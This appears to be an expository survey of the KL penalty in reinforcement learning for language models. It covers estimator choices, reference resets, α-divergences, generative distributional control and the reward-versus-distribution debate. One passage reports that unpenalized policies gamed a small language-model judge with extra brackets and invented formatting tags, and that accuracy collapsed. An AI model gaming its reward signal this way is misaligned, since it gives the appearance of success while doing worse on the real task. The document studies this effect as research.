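Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance may cause the collapse. At least in this example, a more specific cause may be that K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model, as the sign of the gradient shows.

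GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss, so a standard GRPO run with a KL penalty doesn't follow the gradient of J. If responses were one token long, it would maximize reward with a forward KL penalty, and the optimum would differ from π*. For longer responses, the updates may not follow the gradient of any single objective, and Shah and colleagues warn that such updates need not be stable near an optimum.

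The error also affects accuracy. With β = 0.05 and Qwen2.5-7B, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation in forward KL and entropy during training but didn't find one. Raising β lowered accuracy with both estimators, so these tests don't show that coming closer to π* made the models better.

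### Updating the reference model during training

Some developers replace the reference model with the current policy at intervals, a technique called reference resets. If each round of training reaches its optimum, then the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y) ∝ π_{k−1}(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

This is the target for a single round with penalty strength β/k, so five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same target distribution as one round at β = 0.06.

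Ackermann and colleagues compared these two schedules on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and reset the reference every 200 steps. At about step 1,200 the learned rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β matched the results with resets. Lowering β on the same schedule while keeping the original reference model helped, but less than resetting did.

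The table gives the percentage of summaries that beat a reference summary according to the stand-in for the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β separately for each method.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
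| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

The advantage didn't carry over to every task. In the instruction-following experiments, win rates for the three model sizes were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to training settling in flat regions. After each reset, the size of the gradient jumps and then falls. As it falls, the policy becomes less sensitive to small changes in its weights, and the reward model predicts comparisons between the policy's own responses more accurately. They argue that sharp peaks in the learned reward are often errors, which a policy in a flat region avoids. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, which don't fit text. They tested the explanation more directly by dropping the KL penalty and penalizing the size of the gradient instead. This gave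 win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% on instruction following, higher than either version of the KL penalty.

If both schedules had reached the target they are supposed to share, they would have produced the same policy and the same true reward. At least one did not reach it, so knowing π* isn't enough to predict how good the trained model will be. When the learned reward has errors, falling short of π* may even help.

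The experiment is a less clean test than the formula suggests, because Ackermann and colleagues put their KL penalty in the loss, where neither K1 nor K3 gives the gradient of J. With K3, the two schedules have different optima even in principle. In the drinks example with one-token answers, a model trained for five fully optimized rounds at β = 0.3 would suggest water 99.9% of the time, and one trained for one round at β = 0.06 would suggest it 95% of the time. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the training path from that of a different objective. They do show that developers can't assume the formula for π* describes what common software produces.

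### Aiming at the filtered model with another divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues start by choosing the filtered model as the target, then train towards it without a reward or a penalty strength. Reverse KL can't be used because it is infinite for any policy that sometimes fails. They use α-divergences, which for α between 0 and 1 are

D_α(π, filtered model) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α · filtered(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

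This divergence is always finite. It approaches the forward KL, KL(filtered model, π), as α falls to 0, and the reverse KL as α rises to 1. At α = 0.5, Dymetman's policy A, which resembles the filtered model, has a divergence of 0.14 and policy B has 0.76. B becomes the closer policy above about α = 0.92, and at α = 0.95 A has 1.40 and B has 1.03. Low values of α favor policies that cover all the correct answers, and values near 1 favor policies that are rarely wrong.

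On a benchmark of proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, Kruszewski and colleagues varied α and obtained policies with different balances of precision (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) and coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts). They report that their method achieved some of the best available trade-offs between the two, and higher coverage than all earlier methods. Dymetman, a co-author, notes that lower values of α gave more diversity.

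Accuracy with one attempt and accuracy with many attempts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its accuracy with one attempt is 30%, and with 16 attempts it almost always solves both. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, its accuracy rises to 50% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 16, because extra attempts no longer help.

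*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that after RLVR, a model's accuracy over many attempts often falls below its level before training. It identifies the reverse KL penalty as a primary cause and replaces it with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with their average. In tests on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the new method was more accurate than GRPO at one attempt and at many, and it reduced the drop in many-attempt accuracy from before training.

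These gains are evidence that the penalty affects diversity, but it is harder to justify blaming reverse KL for the loss of diversity. In GRPO's usual form, the penalty already acts like a forward KL at each token. But it averages over texts sampled from the policy, so it does little to preserve a solution that the policy no longer begins to generate. The full forward KL averages over texts from the reference model, which still contain that solution. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the direction of the penalty also matters less than its strength and the size of the reward gaps.

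### Training without the penalty

Much recent RLVR drops the KL term. Ackermann and colleagues cite the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples, and say that Kimi K2 kept the term for stability. DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, also used GRPO with the KL penalty in the loss. The developers of DAPO, an open reinforcement learning system, argued in 2025 that removing the penalty lets the model explore more and saves memory. According to Shah and colleagues, Prime-RL, a popular training library, also appears to have removed its KL loss term. These examples show a trend among openly documented models, and companies may train closed models differently.

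Whether dropping the penalty is safe depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One compared the final answer with the correct one, and the other was a score from a small language model acting as judge. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
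|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the answer check, the KL penalty didn't help. With the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty ended up far worse than before training. Unpenalized policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Shah and colleagues also found that training without a penalty worked best on a code-reasoning task with exact checks. The penalty helped when training was asynchronous, with responses coming from versions of the policy several updates old. In those runs, training was unstable without a penalty, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept it stable.

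With β = 0 there is no single target, because every policy that always passes has the same J. The distribution reading could still apply if each update maximized reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. By the formula for reference resets, the run would then pass through the targets for smaller and smaller β and approach the filtered model. Ordinary gradient updates don't work this way, because they reinforce common responses faster than rare ones.

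Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study an idealized version of GRPO without the penalty, in which probability shifts among a few recurring ways of answering a prompt. If the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, the probability of wrong answers falls to zero, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. The correct way of answering that starts with the highest probability ends up with all of it. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction about mistakes by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with a deliberately unreliable checker. Accuracy rose when the checker was better than chance and fell when it was worse.

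In Dymetman's five-response example, this model of training would end up giving the second response 100% of the time, because that response starts with the highest probability of the three that pass. The filtered model gives it 44% of the time. J is the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from the starting probabilities and the update rule. Real runs may stop before one response reaches 100%. GRPO scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt, so when all are correct, their relative scores are zero and the update doesn't change the remaining variety.

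## Reward or distribution: the arguments

Developers who train without the KL penalty have no single target distribution, yet their models improve. This counts against Korbak and colleagues' argument that RLHF works because it fits a distribution, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

### The double dissociation

They call their argument a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. If damage to one area of the brain impairs speech but not memory, and damage to another impairs memory but not speech, the two abilities probably depend on different areas. The argument about RLHF goes as follows:

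1. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimization makes a language model degenerate.
2. Divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well.
3. Therefore divergence minimization accounts for the success of RLHF, and reward maximization does not.

Korbak and colleagues support the first premise by citing reports of repetitive or less fluent text from models trained to maximize reward in translation, summarization, story writing, dialogue and programming. They argue that neither better exploration nor a better reward would help, because a policy that gave only the top-scoring response would be undesirable even if that response really were the best.

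One could still call RLHF reward maximization, because J is the expected value of r − β ln(π/π_ref). But this reward depends on the policy being trained, and Korbak and colleagues object that calling RLHF reward maximization doesn't explain why one would choose this reward.

### Generative distributional control

The evidence for the second premise is generative distributional control (GDC), a method from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. The designer starts by deciding how often certain features should appear in the model's texts. For example, every text should be about sports, and half should mention a woman. Many distributions meet these conditions, and GDC takes the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. It has the form

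p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …)

where each φ is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not, and the weights λ make the shares come out right. If every text must have a feature, its λ goes to infinity, and with only such requirements the target is the filtered model.

One experiment used a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. To raise this share to 50%, the target distribution has to make each biography of a woman 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5 times as probable relative to the others, so λ = ln 12.5 ≈ 2.53. In general, the program finds the weights λ by sampling a batch of texts from the original model and adjusting λ until the reweighted batch has the desired shares.

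A second step trains a policy to approximate the target. It samples texts from a proposal distribution q, initially the original model, and raises the policy's log-probability of each text in proportion to P(y)/q(y), where P is the target before normalization. In the drinks example, if the filter accepts only tea and water, coffee starts with weight 0 and the other two with weight 1, so training begins as supervised learning on the model's own acceptable answers. Whenever the policy gets closer to the target than the proposal is, it becomes the new proposal. If a later proposal suggests tea 50% of the time and water 40%, the weights are 0.6 and 0.25, so on average tea still receives three times as much total weight as water, the same ratio as in the target. This procedure minimizes the forward KL, KL(target, policy).

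Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments that each required one feature. The features were nine single words (some as rare as "amusing", which GPT-2 used in about 6 of every 100,000 texts), four lists of topic words and four classifier verdicts, such as "very positive". They compared GDC with reinforcement learning that maximized the feature, P(y), or the feature minus the KL penalty of Ziegler and colleagues.

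In the samples for "very positive", maximizing the feature produced strings like "High quality performance high quality performance product". Maximizing P(y) produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. The run with the KL penalty produced that sentence 4,418 times and another sentence 3,560 times. The GDC examples that Khalifa and colleagues print each occurred once.

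Across the 17 experiments, GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the most varied output. The run with the KL penalty satisfied the requirement slightly more often, but its output was less varied and its training less stable. GDC still produced some texts without the required feature after 30,000 steps. It also fell short on the biographies:

| Requirement | Feature | Before | After | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
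| Half women | Women | 7.4% | About 36% | 50% |
| Four professions at once | Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| Only scientists, half women | Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 100% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 28.8% | 50% |

### Testing the premises

GDC also samples texts and reinforces them in proportion to a score, so we might suspect that it is reinforcement learning under another name. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show that it isn't. If we treat P(y)/π(y) as the reward, the expected reward under the policy is

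Σ π(y) · P(y)/π(y) = Σ P(y) = Z

This expected reward is the same for every policy that gives each response nonzero probability, so there is nothing to maximize. In the drinks example with β = 1, it is always 1.6. GDC's update is one part of the expected reward's gradient. The other part, which comes from the reward's dependence on the policy, cancels the update exactly.

The KL penalty also makes the reward depend on the policy, but the extra gradient term this adds is zero. The term is proportional to the policy's average of ∇ ln π(y), which equals the gradient of the total probability, and that total is always 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore maximize J. For this reason, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues place the KL-regularized objective between reward maximization and distribution matching.

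They also borrowed a technique from reinforcement learning for GDC. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average, and the natural baseline for GDC is Z. With this baseline, GDC satisfied its constraints better and was more stable with small batches. So the second premise is correct about the objective, although GDC shares many of its techniques with reinforcement learning.

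The word "well" in the second premise is harder to defend. GDC moved every feature in the right direction but missed most of its distributional goals by a wide margin. Minimizing a divergence also doesn't guarantee good text, because the result depends on the target. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on reward plus entropy, which minimizes the reverse KL to the choice distribution, and the model wrote gibberish.

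The first premise is true when a single response has the highest reward. When a checker assigns the reward, many correct answers tie, so reward maximization doesn't require collapse, although gradient ascent may still cause it. The premise also doesn't explain why the KL-penalized run in the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues produced two sentences 80% of the time. That run minimized a divergence, by the identity for J, and still degenerated.

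### Correctness against confidence

More recently, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested the hypothesis that reinforcement learning teaches a model little and mainly sharpens it, making it more confident in answers it already considered likely. They used the KL-regularized objective throughout and varied only the reward and the reference model. The reward was the correctness of the final answer, the reference model's log-probability for the response, or nothing. In some runs they also replaced the reference model with a sharpened version, π_ref raised to a power α. With no reward and β = 1, the optimum is then proportional to π_ref^α.

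They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters for 500 steps and one with 4 billion for 1,000 steps, all on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each final model solved in one attempt. The smaller models were tested on the MATH-500 benchmark and the larger one on the 2024 AIME, a harder school competition.

| Reward and penalty | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
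|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Correctness, no penalty | 51.5 | 66.9 | 40.9 |
| Correctness, β = 0.0001, reference model squared | 50.9 | 66.4 | 44.4 |
| Reference log-probability, no penalty | 1.9 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| No reward, reference model squared | 17.6 | 61.3 | 22.2 |

The results seem at first to reverse the double dissociation. Rewarding correctness without any penalty worked, while fitting a distribution without a task reward made two of the three models worse. With α = 4, fitting a distribution also lowered Qwen2.5-3B to 19.8%.

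Mittal and colleagues trace the failures to response length. Each extra token lowers the probability of a response, so sharpening favors short ones. Suppose the untrained model gives a particular one-token reply with probability 0.001, and otherwise writes one of a huge number of 100-token solutions, each with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If sharpening squares these probabilities, the short reply's becomes 10⁻⁶, while those of all the solutions add up to only about 10⁻³⁰, so the sharpened model practically always gives the one-token reply. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the response length during training, the runs that maximized the reference log-probability ended at 44.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 60.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, both above the untrained models.

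Supporters of the distribution view can reply that π_ref² was a bad target, a failure their view allows for because it distinguishes choosing a target from reaching it. They can also point out that the worst results in the table came from pure reward maximization, with the reference log-probability as the reward. The results depended much more on whether training used information about correctness than on whether the objective called for maximizing or sampling.

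The penalty strength also had an effect that the target doesn't explain. With the ordinary reference model, Llama-3.2-3B solved 49.0% of the problems at β = 0.01 and 50.9% at β = 0.0001. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 36.9% and 45.3%. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the target at β = 0.01 already multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(100), about 10⁴³. This target is almost identical to the filtered model, so lowering β further barely changes it. The improvement must have come from how training moved the model toward the target.

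### From explaining success to naming the objective

Even if both premises held without exception, the conclusion would depend on what counts as success. If success means fluent, varied text, the reference model succeeds completely before any RLHF, since its divergence from itself is zero. RLHF attracted attention because people preferred its results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The KL penalty helps to explain why such a model doesn't degenerate, but its improvement over the reference model comes from the learned reward. Generative distributional control also needs a φ to specify which texts are wanted.

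A factor can also explain success without being the objective. Early stopping often explains why a neural network performs well on new data, but it is not the goal of training. To show that π* is the objective, we would need evidence that the designers wanted that distribution. Their papers give several reasons for the KL penalty.

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) uses a KL penalty to keep a network close to a version of itself trained on real melodies, while a reward enforces rules of music theory. The rules can't capture everything that makes a melody beautiful, and the network trained only on data produced melodies that wandered without structure. The researchers wanted to keep what the network had learned from the data and to keep its output varied, so closeness to the reference model was part of their goal.

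Their comparison of methods shows that the policy's entropy term preserves variety by making the optimum a distribution. One version added the reference model's log-probability to the reward but left out the entropy term, so its optimal policy is deterministic. In the drinks example at β = 1, r + ln π_ref is −0.51 for coffee and tea and −0.92 for water, so the best policy could give coffee every time. Maximizing P(y), as Khalifa and colleagues did in one of their comparisons, fails to preserve variety for the same reason.

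Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy within the range where the learned reward is valid, and in their story-continuation experiments it was "an important part of the task definition". They asked labelers to judge only the style of the text and relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two reasons, adding that the entropy bonus encourages exploration and deters collapse to a single mode. Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason, to limit overoptimization of the reward model.

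Textbooks and surveys have mostly repeated this last reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents the penalty as a way to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) does the same and adds one sentence on the resemblance to Bayesian inference. These statements don't refute Korbak and colleagues' explanation, because designers can be wrong about why their methods work. They are better evidence of what the designers wanted. Most wanted responses that people would judge to be good, and used the reference model to protect that goal. In the work of Jaques and colleagues and in the story experiments, the reference model also supplied part of the goal.

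### Should a good policy be random?

Other AI safety researchers objected when Korbak and colleagues made this argument. One objection is that the best action is usually not random, so a model should give the answer that looks best given the information it has. For example, someone who wants the shortest path through a maze gains nothing from a model that spreads its answers over the ten shortest paths.

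Korbak and colleagues see two benefits in keeping a full distribution even when users want only the best output. Developers can measure how uncertain the model is, and they can use methods that compare many samples, which do better because the most probable output is often poor. Results from Mittal and colleagues support the second point. The untrained Llama-3.2-3B solved 38.2% of the MATH-500 problems in one attempt, but 49.3% when its most common answer in 16 attempts was used.

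Both benefits use the distribution to reach one good answer, so they don't show that the final answer should be random. A weather forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain reports that probability rather than randomly choosing whether to predict rain. The target distribution may also be a poor measure of uncertainty, because a small β makes a modest majority among labelers look like near certainty.

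Critics accept that users sometimes need variety, but argue that designers should then reward it directly. Suppose that exactly one of two methods will solve a problem. Method A is the right one with probability 0.6, and two copies of a model each try once without communicating. If both always choose A, they succeed 60% of the time. If each chooses A with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

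0.6 · [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4 · [1 − q²]

Suppose two copies of a model attempt a problem independently, and exactly one of two methods will work, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If each copy picks the first method with probability q, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is highest at q = 0.6, where it equals 76%. Maximizing a reward for the pair therefore leads to a random policy, even without a reference model. If the second copy could see that the first had failed, it would switch to the other method and the pair would always succeed. On this view, the reference model's variety is not worth preserving for its own sake, because text similar to web text may not contain the right mixture of methods. Critics call closeness to the original distribution a shortcut that developers will need until they can specify what they want.

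Supporters answer that web text is valuable in itself because it contains human knowledge, ways of reasoning and, to some extent, human values. Adjusting that distribution is therefore easier than learning good behavior from scratch, and the reward model has to judge only texts that resemble web text. Supporters also doubt that a perfect reward model will ever exist, and they argue that a Bayesian who distrusts the evidence should keep some weight on the prior.

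Some researchers go further and want the trained model to remain a conditional version of the original, because they expect that human feedback will never be good enough to teach a model to tell the truth about hard questions. Like Hubinger and colleagues, they aim to build a predictor, for which staying close to the data is the purpose of training. This argument is strongest where feedback is least reliable, and it is weak for arithmetic problems whose answers can be checked automatically.

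Another reply is that any method that raises the reward while limiting how fast the policy changes would be enough. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in most early RLHF projects, limits each update, which keeps the policy from moving faster than developers can update the reward model. A careful developer could therefore remove the KL term from the reward. Supporters of the distribution view answer that such limits are implicit KL penalties, so these methods still update a prior. This is only loosely true, because an early-stopped policy generally doesn't match the target distribution for any β.

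Much of the disagreement depends on what developers are building. If a model calls a search engine or holds a long conversation, its responses are actions, and developers may want a policy that takes the best action in each situation. Supporters of the distribution view accept this for agents, but they think choosing the best action matters less for a system that serves as a source of knowledge, where closeness to human writing may be valuable in itself. Critics reply that research on today's language models matters for safety largely because future systems will act as agents.

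### Every target is a reward, and every reward a target

The formula for π* can't settle this dispute because it lets us convert a reward into a target distribution and back. When β is above zero and Z is finite, any reward defines a target, and any distribution p that gives every response some probability is optimal for the reward β ln[p(y)/π_ref(y)].

For example, at β = 1 the choice distribution over drinks is the optimum for rewards of −1.44 for coffee, −0.05 for tea and 1.74 for water. The sharpened target π_ref² is the optimum for a reward of ln π_ref(y), so fitting it is the same as maximizing log-probability under the reference model with a KL penalty.

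Generative distributional control also has an equivalent reward. With a KL penalty at β = 1, a reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman makes half the biographies about women. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say that a reward for individual texts can't express such a goal. That is true if training only maximizes reward, because any positive reward for these biographies would then push the share about women to 100%.

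This reward works for only one reference model. If the reference model wrote about women 20% of the time instead of 7.4%, the same reward would raise the share to 76%, and the designers would have to calculate a new reward to reach their goal of 50%. A developer who trains a model to solve equations, by contrast, keeps the same reward for a correct answer when the reference model changes, and lets the target distribution change.

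Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues describe π* in RLHF as an "emergent" distribution that nobody chose explicitly, and β as a parameter without a clear meaning. In generative distributional control, designers instead specify the target's properties before training starts. Reward maximization and distribution fitting are mathematically equivalent descriptions, but we can still ask which quantity the designers hold fixed when something else changes.

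### Changing the optimizer

If π* is the objective of RLHF, designers choosing between two methods that target the same π* should prefer the one that gets closer to it. Mittal and colleagues report results for two such methods. Power sampling approximates π_ref^α during text generation, without training. Using this method with α = 4, Llama-3.2-3B solved 46.3% of the MATH-500 problems. When the model was instead trained towards the same distribution, it solved 9.2% at the end of training and 39.9% at its best checkpoint.

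The power sampler is approximate. At α = 1 it should reproduce the untrained model, but it solved 30.5% of the problems, compared with the model's 38.2%. Still, Mittal and colleagues conclude that sampling helps because limited computation keeps the sampler from fully reaching the sharpened distribution. In their runs that maximized the reference log-probability, the training reward kept rising after accuracy on new problems had begun to fall, so a designer who wanted correct answers would keep an earlier checkpoint than the one with the highest reward.

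Developers also change π* without treating this as a change of goal. When Shah and colleagues compared the reverse KL penalty with GRPO's usual penalty, which has a different optimum, they kept the task the same and judged both by accuracy on mathematics and science tests.

### Changing the recipe after disappointing results

In the 2019 summarization project, the models copied whole sentences and labelers approved. Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with labelers, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback, to bring the learned reward closer to what the researchers meant by a good summary. In the new project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

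Designers have also changed the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. If every run had reached π*, the divergences would have been the same, so not every run reached it. Ziegler and colleagues then let β vary until the divergence reached a chosen value, which meant that the target π* also changed. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

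Later projects replaced the reference model or reshaped the penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes and resets the reference model each round. Tuning β alone raised the score from a stand-in for human judgement, but by less than the full method did. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty at each token by the pretrained model's certainty, which leaves the policy freer to explore where that model was unsure. This beat the standard penalty on addition problems. Each of these changes gives the KL-regularized objective a different optimum, and the researchers judged them by how well the resulting policies performed.

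Khalifa and colleagues kept their target distribution even though their policies still produced some texts without the required feature. They suggested adding a sampling method that would reach the target exactly in the limit. They treated the target as the objective and the remaining mismatch as an error in reaching it, as we would expect of designers who wanted a particular distribution. This approach is rare in work on RLHF.

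### Setting β to zero

If designers can drop the KL term and still get what they want, the reference model was a means to that end. Training on math problems with checkable answers comes close to this case. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better without the penalty, and Qwen2.5-3B did equally well without it and with β = 0.0001. Qwen3-4B solved 40.9% of the 2024 AIME problems without the penalty and 45.3% with β = 0.0001, but on a Harvard–MIT competition it solved 16.6% without the penalty and 16.0% with it. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of this size may not mean much.

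The answer changes when the reward is less reliable. When Ackermann and colleagues used a small language model as the judge, the larger policy needed the KL penalty to keep it from exploiting the judge's mistakes. The penalty would have been unnecessary with a judge that had no exploitable mistakes, as it was when the same experiments used an answer check instead.

In the story experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, labelers judged only style, so even a perfect model of their judgements would have measured only style. With β at zero, the policy could have written cheerful but incoherent text without losing reward. Coherence came from the reference model, so removing the KL penalty would have removed part of the task.
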